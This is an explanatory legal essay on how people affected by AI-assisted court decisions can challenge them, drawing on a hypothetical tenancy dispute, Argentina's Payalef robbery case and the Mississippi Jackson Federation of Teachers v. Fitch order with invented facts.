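# Contestability of AI legal advice: how the people affected can challenge it

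## What contestability means in court and how AI advice affects it

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected party, the person whose rights or duties a decision settles, to learn the grounds of that decision, challenge them and have them reconsidered. Courts have long provided for it through hearings, published reasons and appeals. AI complicates it because judges, clerks, arbitrators and lawyers now use AI systems to summarise evidence, research the law and draft text, and people without lawyers ask the same systems what their rights are. Most of these systems use a language model, which is an AI system trained to produce text. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) mentions a German system that sorts and searches case files and a Dutch pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts. The affected party may never see what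 such a system produced.

For example, suppose a tenant sues her landlord over mould in her apartment. Her lease gives her 30 days from discovering a defect to report it in writing. She found the mould on February 10 and emailed the landlord 22 days later, on March 4. The landlord replied on April 2. She files the exchange as an exhibit, printed with the newest message on top, as is usual for email. The judge is busy and asks an AI assistant to summarise the file. The summary gives the date of her notice as April 2, the date at the top of the first page, which would make her notice 51 days after she found the mould and three weeks late.

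At this stage the error would take a minute to fix if the judge turned to page two of the exhibit, which has the right date, or mentioned the date aloud at the hearing. The judge does neither. The landlord's defence is that the tenant never aired the apartment, so both sides spend the hearing on ventilation, and she has no reason to bring up a date that nobody disputes. The judge rules for the landlord and writes that, on the whole of the evidence, the tenant did not meet her obligations under the lease. She takes this to be about ventilation, so she challenges the ventilation finding on appeal. The appeal court sees no clear mistake in how the trial judge weighed that evidence and dismisses the appeal. Then the time for any further challenge runs out.

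eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026), a summary of a guide written for judges, lists summarising briefs and exhibits among the promising uses of AI, and weighing evidence among the inappropriate ones. The judge here kept to a permitted use and nobody broke an obvious rule, but the summary still determined the outcome of the case.

### The procedural rules that might have caught the error

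The right to be heard entitles each side to know the case against it and to answer before the judge decides. The tenant got a hearing, but not on the point that decided her case. In the United States, the right is part of due process. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on automated decisions by government, cites two Supreme Court cases for it. *Mullane v. Central Hanover* (1950) requires notice that is reasonably likely to reach people and gives them a chance to object. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) adds that the hearing must suit the person's capacities and circumstances. In Europe, the right comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights explains in its *Guide on Article 6* (2024) that the article guarantees only procedural fairness, which means that the court hears both parties and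 puts them on an equal footing. Lawyers call this an adversarial process, in which each side sees and answers what reaches the decision-maker.

A ban on private (*ex parte*) communications with the judge protects the same process. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015), a judge may not consider communications about a pending case made outside the parties' presence. Court staff whose job is to help the judge decide are an exception, but if a staff member brings up a fact from outside the record, the judge may not base a decision on it without telling the parties and letting them respond. The judge also may not investigate the facts independently, online or anywhere else.

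How this rule applies to an AI assistant is unsettled. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, argues that a judge's reliance on a language model may itself be an improper *ex parte* communication, and the National Center for State Courts (2024) thought that AI-generated material could arguably count as outside information. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares AI output to the work of a paralegal or law clerk, which the judge may use but has to check. The Massachusetts wording does little to support either view. It exempts "court personnel" and defines an *ex parte* communication as one with a party or another "person", and software is none of these. The answer hardly matters for the tenant, because the assistant worked only from her own exhibit, and a rule against outside facts does not obviously cover a misreading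 of evidence already in the record. One could argue that a notice date found nowhere in the record is an outside fact, but someone would first have to spot it.

The duty to give reasons requires the judge to publish and sign a justification. It concerns the stated reasons, not the judge's thought process while deciding. The European Court of Human Rights does not require a detailed answer to every argument, but a party can expect a specific and express reply to submissions that are decisive for the outcome. In *Aykhan Akhundov v. Azerbaijan* (2023), the national courts annulled a man's title to property without addressing time limits that could have barred the claim, and the guide lists the case as an example of arbitrary reasoning. ACA-Europe (2025), an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, reports a December 2025 judgment, not yet final, that found a breach of a final court's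 duty to explain why it refused a party's request.

The court's duty to reply covers only what a party has argued, and the tenant had argued nothing about dates. Courts must also give adequate reasons for their decisions, so her best ground of appeal was probably that the judgment was vague, but she thought she understood the judgment.

Appeal is the last of these protections. The European Court of Human Rights expects a court reviewing an official's decision to be able to re-examine the facts central to the case, and either decide afresh or send the matter back. But facts become harder to reopen as a case moves to higher courts. The European Court itself will not normally correct a national court's factual error unless it is "manifest", meaning that no reasonable court could have made it. Mistaking the landlord's reply for the tenant's notice might qualify, but the mistake could be challenged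 only if someone knew the judge had made it.

### Contestability, recourse and explanation

Landau and colleagues define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Information meets their *triggering* standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and their *overturn* standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Page two of the exhibit would have met the triggering standard at once. To get the judgment overturned, the tenant would also have had to show that the date decided the case, and only the judge knew that.

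Huang and Grote assume that the machine decides alone. They set aside decisions that a human makes with a machine's help, because the challenger must then also work out how the human used the output, and a person can misuse a sound recommendation or spot a bad one. Courts that use an AI assistant are nearly always in this harder situation.

Recourse differs from a challenge in that the person accepts the decision as correct and changes their own circumstances to get a better result next time. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview might look for an internship. Recourse is cooperative and aimed at a future decision, whereas a challenge is adversarial and disputes a past one. Usage varies, and *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes recourse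 as one form that contestability has taken. For courts, it is better to distinguish the two. Recourse for the tenant would be advice to report mould within 30 days in future, but she had already reported it within that time.

The same sentence can serve either purpose. Suppose the court had written to her, "You would have won if you had given notice by March 12." This is useful advice for her next tenancy, but it would also reveal the mistake to someone who suspected one. Statements that describe what change in the facts would have changed the outcome are called counterfactual explanations, and Huang and Grote are pessimistic about them as a basis for challenge. Many can be true at once; the tenant might also have won with a surveyor's report on the damp. Whoever issues the explanation can therefore choose the harmless one, which Huang and Grote call "explanation hacking", a term they borrow.

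Explanation is also different from contestability, because a person can have a good explanation of a decision but no way to challenge it. A person might also get a review without an explanation, for example because of a warning that the model was unsure of its answer. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly finds, by formal means, that explanations support only the weaker grades of challenge. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and asked them to imagine that a risk-scoring system designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The participants wanted someone to help them make sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. The scenario was hypothetical and involved a city agency, but a self-represented litigant, someone who conducts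 a case without a lawyer, plausibly needs much the same from a court.

### Why a challenger needs a justification

If the court had given the tenant a full technical description of the assistant, including its error rate and how it processes text, she could not have used it to make her challenge. She needed a reason she could dispute, such as "the lease requires notice within 30 days, and the tenant gave notice on April 2". Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish more generally between descriptive explanations, which set out how an outcome came about, and justifications, which give reasons why it is supposed to be right. A challenger needs a justification because only a claim that the outcome is right gives them something to deny.

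"Justification" has several meanings in this literature. Kolářová and Schmude use it mainly for the norms and values behind an institution's use of a system, and Huang and Grote use it for the case for using a model at all. Yurrita and colleagues come closest to what a judge does when they define a justification as showing that a decision is appropriate by reference to a norm. A judge's stated reasons are justifications of this kind. The judge names a rule, finds facts and applies the rule to them, and a party can challenge any of those steps.

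Kolářová and Schmude propose four principles for designing justifications. Justifications should be *normative*, setting out the values and aims involved, and *argumentative*, giving more than one point of view. They should also be *challengeable*, open to opposition rather than presented as final, and *relational*, suited to the relationship between the institution and the person. One of their examples concerns a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, and it gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm people. A summary written this way for a judge would have had to include the tenant's best answer to the charge of lateness, and looking for that answer might well have turned up the March 4 email.

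Their position paper argues that justifications can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. This is welcome when the decision is right, but when it is wrong, a fluent justification can discourage people from bringing a good challenge. The tenant therefore also needs some basic description, namely the page of the exhibit that the date came from. She can use the justification to identify what to dispute and the page reference to prove her point.

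### Three accounts of why challenge matters

How much a court owes the tenant depends on why she should be able to challenge the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar take the main answers to this question from the philosophy of procedure and work out what each implies for AI in court.

On one account, challenge matters because it corrects errors. The economic version, which comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, holds that procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts. To satisfy this account, an assistant would have to explain its specific output, since general accuracy figures will not reveal a wrong date. The explanation would also have to be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output and not merely a plausible justification. Otherwise challengers waste their effort on the wrong point, as the tenant did with ventilation.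 But on this account, a court could also drop the safeguard when it costs more than the errors it prevents, as it very well might in a small tenancy claim. The best reply is that many courts may use the same assistant, and if it misdates one email chain, it will probably misdate others.

Some sceptics argue that explanations are wasted on litigants, who cannot audit an AI system and whose lawyers usually cannot either. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss this argument under the name "transparency fallacy". It is strong when the problem is hidden bias in training data, but very weak when the system has misread an exhibit that a tenant knows better than anyone else in court.

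A second account rests on rights and dignity, and its supporters divide over this question of faithfulness. For the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a person with the law on their side is entitled to win even if society would do better otherwise. A wrong judgment is then a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot cancel. Dworkin did not claim a right to the most accurate procedure possible, but his view still requires explanations that lead to the real error. Theories centred on dignity hold instead that the court must consult a litigant as a reasoning person, so what counts is the chance to take part in the argument. Some writers who take this view think it a double standard to demand a machine's true inner workings, because nobody sees a judge's either, and parties have always argued with the reasons a judge gives. On that view the assistant's output could stay sealed, provided the judge gave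 reasons for relying on it that the tenant could answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar see a danger of "procedural fetishism" here, in which the court follows the required procedure but leaves the error uncorrected.

The third account treats challenge as part of a relationship between court and citizen. Research on how people experience procedures has found that they care about fair treatment apart from the result, because they take it as a sign of whether they count as members of the community. They should get "voice", meaning an authority that listens attentively, even when listening cannot change the outcome. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, supports this with a different argument, that accuracy does not make power rightful and that people need a "credible second look". An assistant built for this purpose would have to give explanations the tenant could follow without training,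 and someone at the court would have to hear her response.

The relational account has a weakness, since a kind and readable explanation can soothe people while the mistake stands. Metikoš and van Domselaar still prefer it, provided that explanations are faithful and litigants have the practical means to use them. They accept that this may require simpler models and sometimes reduce accuracy. For an error like the tenant's, the trade-off is much smaller. A page reference for each factual statement would be easy to read, help her find the error and give her something to argue with. The accounts differ on whether she may see the summary itself.

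### How the advice arises and where challenge fails

A language model takes in text, here the judge's request and the contents of the file, and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. It adds one fragment and repeats this until the answer is complete. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board puts it more simply, saying that the tool predicts the next word from what people have most commonly written. This describes the mechanism correctly but leaves out that developers train the models further to give good answers, and that many legal tools first fetch cases or documents for the model to work from. The model can still make mistakes because it writes what is likely. For example, it may wrongly give the date at the top of a page as the document's date, because the two are usually the same. It may also cite a case that does not exist, and such a fabricated citation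 can look just like a real one. The model writes its reasons by the same process as its conclusions, so a convincing reason does not prove that the model used it to reach the conclusion.

Between this output and the affected party, challenge can fail at four points.

**The parties may not know that the court used AI.** Landau and colleagues call notice an essential prerequisite of contestability. Disclosure means telling the parties that the court used AI, for what task, and, in some versions, what the AI produced. In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board noted that the state's judges and their staff had no duty to disclose their use of AI, though it advised them to keep track of it.

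**The parties do not see the output.** The summary in the tenant's case served the same purpose as a bench memo, an internal summary and analysis that staff prepare for a judge and that the parties normally do not see. Secrecy of deliberation, which keeps a judge's private reflection, drafts and consultations with staff from the parties, would ordinarily cover it. Even when outsiders send papers to a judge, the European Court of Human Rights has rejected complaints about non-disclosure where the document contained nothing new and clearly had no influence on the decision. It does so more readily when the national court has stated that it ignored the document. A party who has never seen the document will struggle to argue that it influenced the decision.

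The reasons a judge gives for a decision may not be the ones that led to it. This could happen long before AI, but an AI assistant can introduce a second mismatch, because the reasons in its summary may not be what produced its conclusion. A judge who adopts those reasons in good faith has no way to tell.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the reader could have found to be wrong. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025) warns judges about "anchoring" on an AI system's answer, and about accepting answers because they fit what the judge already believes. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights found that France's highest administrative court had not exercised full jurisdiction when it treated a minister's opinion on a treaty as binding and the applicant had no opportunity to challenge it. The parallel with AI is loose because no rule binds a judge to an AI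 summary, but a judge who never checks one ends up in a similar position. As of late 2025, Metikoš and van Domselaar knew of no case law on what Article 6 means for AI in court.

Some of these failures do more damage than others. If the judge had written "April 2" in the judgment, the tenant would have caught the error without knowing that AI was involved, but she would have learned nothing about the date if the court had told her only that it had used AI. This favours good stated reasons over disclosure, though not conclusively, because some errors don't show in a judgment. If the summary had left out one of her exhibits, she could have discovered the omission only by reading the summary.

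### Who can see the output

| Who uses the assistant | Who sees its output | What the affected party can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The judge | The signed judgment |
| Clerk | The clerk, and the judge in whatever form the clerk passes it on | The signed judgment |
| Litigant or lawyer | The user | Whatever the user files or argues in court |

An AI assistant used by a clerk is harder to check than one used by the judge, because the judge may read the clerk's memo without knowing which sentences the AI wrote. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court makes judges responsible for supervising staff, but that only helps if the clerk tells the judge that they used AI.

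The position is nearly reversed for a litigant's AI assistant. Anything it contributes to a filing goes to the other side, who have a strong incentive to find mistakes. The litigant's exchange with the assistant is not automatically disclosed, and parties now litigate whether an opponent can obtain it. Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* reprints two American cases relevant to this question, *U.S. v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

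Advice that leads to no filing gets no such scrutiny, and self-represented litigants are the most exposed to it. Suppose the tenant had asked her own AI assistant whether to sue, and it had misread the same printout. The answer would have been that she was three weeks late. She would probably have dropped the claim, leaving no judgment to appeal.

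## The Esquel conviction: may a party challenge how AI was used, or only the judge's reasons?

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery and left a line from an AI chatbot in the judgment. The local criminal appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) because nobody could tell how the judge had used the chatbot. The province's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment on March 13, 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that courts review the reasons a judge signs, not how the judge arrived at them.

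### The trial and the leftover line

On November 17, 2023, someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Police collected security camera footage from three places nearby. The officer who studied it said he recognised Raúl Amelio Payalef and a grey Renault Clio like the one Payalef usually drove. An expert on the prosecution's staff then compared the footage with photographs of him. The images did not allow a full technical comparison, but the expert reported a close resemblance. The prosecution never played the footage at the trial.

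Payalef's lawyer called witnesses who said Payalef was at work in another town. The lawyer argued that a resemblance meant little in Esquel, where many people share Payalef's Mapuche descent. He also challenged the validity of the footage and the expert's report. He said the defence had never been able to check the records of how police extracted the footage, and that it had received notice of an expert examination on January 3, but the report was dated January 8.

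Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted Payalef and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison. In point IV of his written judgment of June 4, 2025, he rejected both objections. He wrote that questions about the records belong in the preliminary hearing and that the defence had shown no concrete harm. He answered the objection about the dates by writing that experts commonly finish a report some days after an examination. A line just above point IV translates as "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Richeri had promised at the start of the judgment to write plainly, so that the accused could follow how he reached the decision and challenge it.

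Payalef appealed against the assessment of the evidence and the sentence. Neither his lawyer nor the prosecutors mentioned AI, in writing or at the hearing on September 30. The three appeal judges came across the line themselves when they read point IV to see how Richeri had answered the defence. One of them, Martín Zacchino, considered whether a junior staff member might have written it, but Richeri had no such staff, and the "neutral" Spanish was typical of a chatbot.

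### What the province's AI rules required

The high court had issued rules on AI nine weeks before the judgment. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025), adopted on April 1 as Acuerdo 5435/2025, allow judges and court staff to use generative AI for tasks such as generating ideas, drafting documents and summarising information, but forbid delegating judicial decisions to it. Users must supervise the output before and after they apply it, and check it against reliable sources. Trained professionals must review everything an AI system produces before it enters a case. Users must also protect confidential data, for instance by anonymising it and working on secure platforms.

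The directives mention transparency only as a general aim. They do not expressly require anyone to record the use of AI or tell the parties about it, and they set no consequence for a judgment written in breach of them. Both gaps mattered in Payalef's case. Courts elsewhere differ on disclosure, even within Argentina, where the high court of La Pampa province has since approved a protocol requiring judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026).

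### The appeal court's case for reviewing the process

The three judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel each wrote an opinion, and all voted to annul. Carina Estefanía, who wrote first, began with human control. She reasoned that Richeri had, at the very least, not supervised the output properly, because he had signed a judgment with part of a chat still in it. She also noticed that he wrote at the end of point IV that he had accepted the footage and the report for the assessment he "developed in the following pages", as if he had weighed the evidence first and decided afterwards whether it was valid. Because point IV named people involved in the trial, she inferred that he had not protected their identities when he used the chatbot.

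Her main concern was traceability, meaning the ability to follow how the judge reached his conclusion. Richeri had not recorded which tool he used, for what task or with what instructions, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could tell how much of the reasoning was his. She connected this to two constitutional guarantees. Argentina's "natural judge" guarantee allows only a judge designated in advance by law to try a person, and requires that judge to decide the case personally. Chubut's constitution also requires judges to give adequate logical and legal reasons. Estefanía thought Richeri had probably delegated the decision, but she did not find that he had.

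Zacchino examined the leftover line phrase by phrase. He reasoned that its presence alone did not void the judgment, because the directives permit judges to use AI. "Re-edited" might describe harmless tidying. "Without citations" troubled him more, since a reader who cannot see the sources cannot check whether they are real or fit the case. "Copy and paste" proved that the chatbot had produced some of the text but did not show how much. His reading of "without citations" is open to doubt, because chatbots often add source markers to their answers and Richeri may only have wanted those removed.

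Hernán Dal Verme tied the problem most closely to the right of appeal, which requires that a convicted person have an effective chance to challenge the arguments behind the conviction. Chubut's code of criminal procedure forbids judges to replace reasons with dogmatic assertions, and he argued that reasons of unknown origin are no better. He checked the record of the oral verdict to see whether Richeri had explained himself there, but found only a statement that Richeri had dealt with the two objections.

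This comparison with dogmatic assertion is the weakest step in the court's argument. A dogmatic assertion gives the losing side nothing to answer, but point IV contained ordinary legal reasons, and Payalef's lawyer disputed them on appeal. The court's argument about who should bear the uncertainty is stronger. Only Richeri knew what he had asked the chatbot to do. If the doubt counts against the accused, he goes to prison on reasons that may not be his judge's own and has no way to find out, whereas counting it against the judgment requires only a second trial.

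On October 15, 2025, the court ordered that second trial, before a different judge who could not impose a heavier sentence. It barred the prosecution from using the new trial to show the footage it had failed to play at the first. The judges declined to rule on the evidence themselves because theirs would have been the first valid ruling on the objections, and Payalef would have lost his right to have a second court review it. They also referred Richeri's conduct to the high court, which supervises the province's judges.

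### The high court's case for reviewing only the reasons

The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut agreed with them. The court began with the code of criminal procedure, which treats annulment as exceptional. A court may annul a decision only if an irregularity affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm, and uncertainty about how a judge wrote the decision does not meet that test.

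The court then said that an appeal examines whether the reasons in the judgment are rational, sufficient and consistent. Judges form their views through scholarship, precedents, academic exchanges and tools, technological or otherwise. The court regarded all of this as part of the judge's own intellectual work, which has legal significance only through the reasons in the judgment. The law does not require judges to document the tools they used. Deliberation is secret under the code, and judges would be less free to decide if they had to account for all the material they considered or rejected.

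The directives did not change this. The court, which had written them, confirmed that judges must follow them. But the directives regulate conduct and cannot amend the code, which sets the grounds for annulment. Nobody could reconstruct how Richeri wrote point IV, but that did not prove that the chatbot had replaced his judgment or damaged the defence. The court therefore found neither a substantial effect on constitutional guarantees nor concrete harm.

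Much of this is persuasive. The directives' text supports the high court on documentation, since Estefanía had to derive a duty to record AI use from general principles of transparency and supervision. The high court's rule also makes the outcome of an appeal depend on the quality of the judgment. Under the appeal court's approach, the conviction was overturned because Richeri forgot to delete a line, and Estefanía acknowledged that without that line the judges would never have discovered the chatbot. A more careful judge could have used AI in the same way, and the conviction would have stood. A new trial would also make the victims and witnesses go through the case again.

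But the high court also required human control that is "real, critical and prior" to the decision, without explaining how anyone could enforce this on appeal. It said the appeal court should have accepted the will and the reasons in the judgment as the judge's own. This is a presumption of authorship, and the court did not make clear what could rebut it. If Richeri had left in a line such as "Since you asked me to decide, here is the verdict", that would be strong evidence of delegation, which the high court forbids, and upholding the conviction would be strange. But if that line could count, then evidence about the process is sometimes relevant, and the two courts' real disagreement is over how much of it a party needs.

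### Can a party prove harm from a process it may not see?

Some errors can be proved from the judgment alone. In point IV, Richeri described the footage as "presented and reproduced", although the prosecution had never played it at the trial. Zacchino pointed this out in a footnote. The chatbot may have made it up, or Richeri may have misremembered, but this makes no difference to an appeal against the stated reasons because the trial record contradicts the statement either way. The high court did not discuss this mistake when it found no concrete harm. But Payalef's lawyer had already complained that the judge never saw the footage, so the point remained available to him.

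Other errors are not visible in the text. Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether that information had influenced its answer on the validity of the evidence. If it had, point IV could still read as it does. Payalef would need the chat to show this kind of harm, but the high court's rule does not let him demand it.

A defender of the high court would reply that if the reasons in point IV are legally sound, the evidence was valid and a biased chatbot did Payalef no harm. This argument works for questions that an appeal court can decide for itself, and whether a missing record invalidates footage is largely such a question. It works much less well for questions on which appeal judges tend to defer to the trial judge, such as which witnesses to believe. They defer because the trial judge heard the witnesses and weighed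 what they said, so they have no reason to defer if a chatbot did the weighing. The leftover line would have been far more worrying if it had appeared above the passage in which Richeri rejected the alibi witnesses.

Written reasons used to be better evidence that a judge had decided with care. Parties have never been able to prove that a judge skimmed the file or decided on a hunch, and courts have relied on written reasons anyway. Zacchino quotes the legal scholar Fernando Díaz Cantón, who argues that the duty to write reasons affects how judges decide, because people who must justify a conclusion have to be more rational and self-critical from the start. A judge can now get good-looking reasons for a conclusion from AI without that effort, and those reasons may not reflect how the conclusion was reached.

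By Huang and Grote's standards, the leftover line justified a review but was weak grounds for overturning a conviction. Yet neither judgment mentions anyone asking Richeri which chatbot he had used, what he had typed or whether he had made up his mind before using it.

Colombia's Constitutional Court did ask a judge to explain his use of AI, in a 2024 case that *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) compares with Payalef's. A mother had gone to court to have her autistic son's therapies exempted from co-payments. The judge who heard her appeal ruled for the boy and reproduced his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. He told the Constitutional Court that he had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot, and the court accepted this. Giammalva Bonfigli objects that nobody can verify when a judge decided, so any judge can give the same answer. That is right, but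 asking also puts the judge on record, and giving a higher court a false answer is a serious risk. The Colombian parties could also read and dispute what the chatbot had contributed, which Payalef could not.

### Would review of the process expose every judge's notes?

The high court's strongest objection to disclosure is the secrecy of deliberation. Judges need to try out a bad argument or write down a doubt about a witness without the losing side quoting it on appeal. If parties could demand everything that went into a judgment, judges would write less down, and many appeals would turn into disputes about drafts. The high court listed AI tools alongside scholarship and academic exchanges. If a party may inspect a judge's chat with an AI tool, it is not obvious why the judge's marginal notes should stay private.

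The objection is stronger against some disclosures than others. Saying "I used a chatbot to edit the section on the footage" reveals almost nothing about the judge's thinking. The judge's instructions to the chatbot can reveal more. "Write reasons for rejecting the defence's objection" shows which way the judge was leaning, and a series of abandoned versions shows hesitation. Estefanía complained that she did not know what instructions Richeri had given, so the high court had grounds for concern. But its rule lets a judge withhold even the fact that a chatbot was used.

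A court could also keep a record without opening it to the parties. Judges might store their chats under seal, and a reviewing court might read them only after a concrete sign that something had gone wrong. The appeal court in Esquel read a sentence Richeri had published, and did not search his computer or demand his drafts. A rule limited to signs of that kind would keep nearly all judges' notes private, but it would also catch very few judges.

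A judge who types a case into a commercial chatbot arguably shares part of the deliberation with a company. Giammalva Bonfigli notes that these services run on private firms' servers, often abroad, and that the firms, unlike a clerk, are not bound by confidentiality. This supports courts running their own systems, but it does little to weaken the case for secrecy towards the parties, since the high court's concern was interference with the judge and a chat stored on a server does not put pressure on the judge. Giammalva Bonfigli's example of a court-run alternative is Prometea, which prosecutors in Buenos Aires developed from 2017 and which keeps its data on state servers. But Prometea chooses among fixed outcomes in repetitive cases, which makes it much easier to audit than a chatbot that writes free text.

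### The comparison with law clerks

Giammalva Bonfigli shares the appeal court's worry but doubts its constitutional argument. Clerks routinely draft judgments that judges revise and sign, and nobody seriously claims that this breaches the natural judge guarantee. The guarantee therefore cannot require judges to write every word. He is also not persuaded by the objection that a chatbot does not understand what it writes, because the guarantee concerns the person who signs.

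He then looks for a difference between the clerk and the chatbot. A clerk is an official whom the court can identify and discipline, knows the file, and works under the judge's supervision. These differences don't settle the matter, since some judges sign clerks' drafts unread and others could check a chatbot's draft carefully. But together they give the court system some way to find out whether the judge did the job, if only by questioning the clerk. When a judge uses a chatbot privately, the court system can question only the judge.

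In his view, the test should be whether others can verify that the judge critically reviewed the text. He proposes that judges log the tool, their questions and the answers, and check the content before using it. They would also anonymise personal data, tell the parties that they used AI, and declare that they have reviewed the text and adopt it as their own. The declaration would make clear that the judge is responsible if no review took place, though it would not prove that one did.

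He admits that traceability, as the appeal court applied it, detects carelessness but not deliberate delegation. His log has a similar weakness because the judge keeps it. A court-run system could record every exchange automatically, but a judge who wanted to avoid the record could use a phone. He answers that no safeguard eliminates fraud, and that a duty to keep records at least makes evasion harder. This seems right, and the duty matters most for honest judges, who currently have no standard way to show that they checked the output.

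His account of Richeri is harsher than the evidence supports. He concludes that the judge exercised no critical control and did not read the whole text he signed. The line shows only that Richeri missed one sentence. Richeri may have drafted point IV himself, asked the chatbot to tidy it, and pasted the result without looking at the top. In a note added after the reversal, Giammalva Bonfigli observes that the high court also requires the judge to exercise critical control, and that it is still unclear how to verify this.

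The criminal appeal court in Morón, also in Argentina, took a position close to the high court's in a case about a lawyer. It found that the lawyer had written an appeal with generative AI and left fragments of the chat in it. Diario Judicial (2026) reports that the court held that using AI is not in itself a ground of nullity, and that the consequences depend on the substance of the complaints and on actual harm. This position is easier to accept for a lawyer's filing than for a judgment, because the other side can answer the filing before the court relies on it, whereas Payalef saw point IV only after Richeri had convicted him.

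### The case after the reversal

The high court sent the case back to the appeal court, where new judges must decide Payalef's original objections and follow the high court's ruling on AI. No report of their decision seems to have been published as of early December 2026. The reversal left Payalef much worse off in practice. He had won a new trial at which the prosecution could not play the footage, and he now has an appeal against the original conviction instead.

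The high court revoked only the annulment and the order for a new trial, so the referral of Richeri's conduct remained in effect. Richeri was still sentencing defendants in September 2026. *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (Guajardo, 2026) describes a judgment to which Richeri attached a letter explaining the decision to the victim in plain language.

Discipline is a sensible response to a breach of the data rules, since a second robbery trial would not recover names that a judge had already sent to a company. Discipline does much less for Payalef. An investigation might uncover the evidence he would need to prove that Richeri delegated the decision, but the high court's ruling does not entitle him to see it.

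## The Mississippi schools case: an AI-assisted order with invented facts

On July 20, 2025, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal judge in Mississippi blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. His order contained invented parties, quotations and witness statements, and one of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft it. The errors were visible in the order itself, so the state could challenge them without access to the judge's process, the issue that had divided the Argentine courts. The state got a corrected order within three days. It got an explanation only after three months and a letter from a senator, and the appeal court did not take the case away from the judge until October 2026.

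### The restraining order

In April 2025, Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and from keeping offices or courses that promote certain listed concepts. A school that breaks the law repeatedly can lose state funds. A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that the law was vague and restricted free speech. The state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, defended it. The judge, Henry Wingate, granted the plaintiffs a temporary restraining order, which pauses enforcement until the court can hear the matter properly.

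*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) describes the errors that the appeal court later listed. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, including "critical race theory". It said, without evidence in the record, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also cited declarations (signed witness statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the record and may not exist.

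The invented facts mostly helped the plaintiffs. To get a restraining order, they had to show a threat of irreparable harm, and cancelled programmes are evidence of harm. A language model drafting an order that grants relief is likely to supply such facts, because these orders usually contain them. This is only a plausible explanation, since nobody has published the clerk's instructions to Perplexity.

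### The replacement and the missing original

*Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (Corder, 2025) reports that both sides noticed the mistakes. On July 22 the state consulted the plaintiffs and filed an unopposed motion to clarify or correct the order. Wingate granted it the next day. He removed the original order from the docket, the court's public list of filings, and replaced it with a new version. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the new version had a filing stamp of July 20 but a signature dated July 22.

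The corrected order still cited an invented case, a 1974 appeal decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Vance and Bose (2025) report in *AI ruling?* that they could not find the decision, and the appeal court later confirmed that it does not exist. Press accounts of the state's motion mention wrong parties, allegations, quotations and declarations, but no case citations. Whoever corrected the order seems to have fixed only the errors the state had raised.

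On July 28 the state asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain its errors. *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) reports that the state expected an appeal and argued that the appeal court would need a complete record. The state also pointed out that newspapers had already quoted the order's incorrect passages and that their readers could no longer find the order.

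Wingate refused on August 1. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he attributed the problems to "clerical errors" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. Mealey's *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (2025) reports that he found nothing requiring a court to preserve an opinion it had corrected, and that he considered the request for clarification beyond the scope of Rule 60, the federal rule on correcting and reopening judgments. He may have been right that no rule obliged him to explain himself, but "clerical" is much harder to defend, since lawyers normally use the word for a slip in recording what the court meant, such as a wrong digit in a date.

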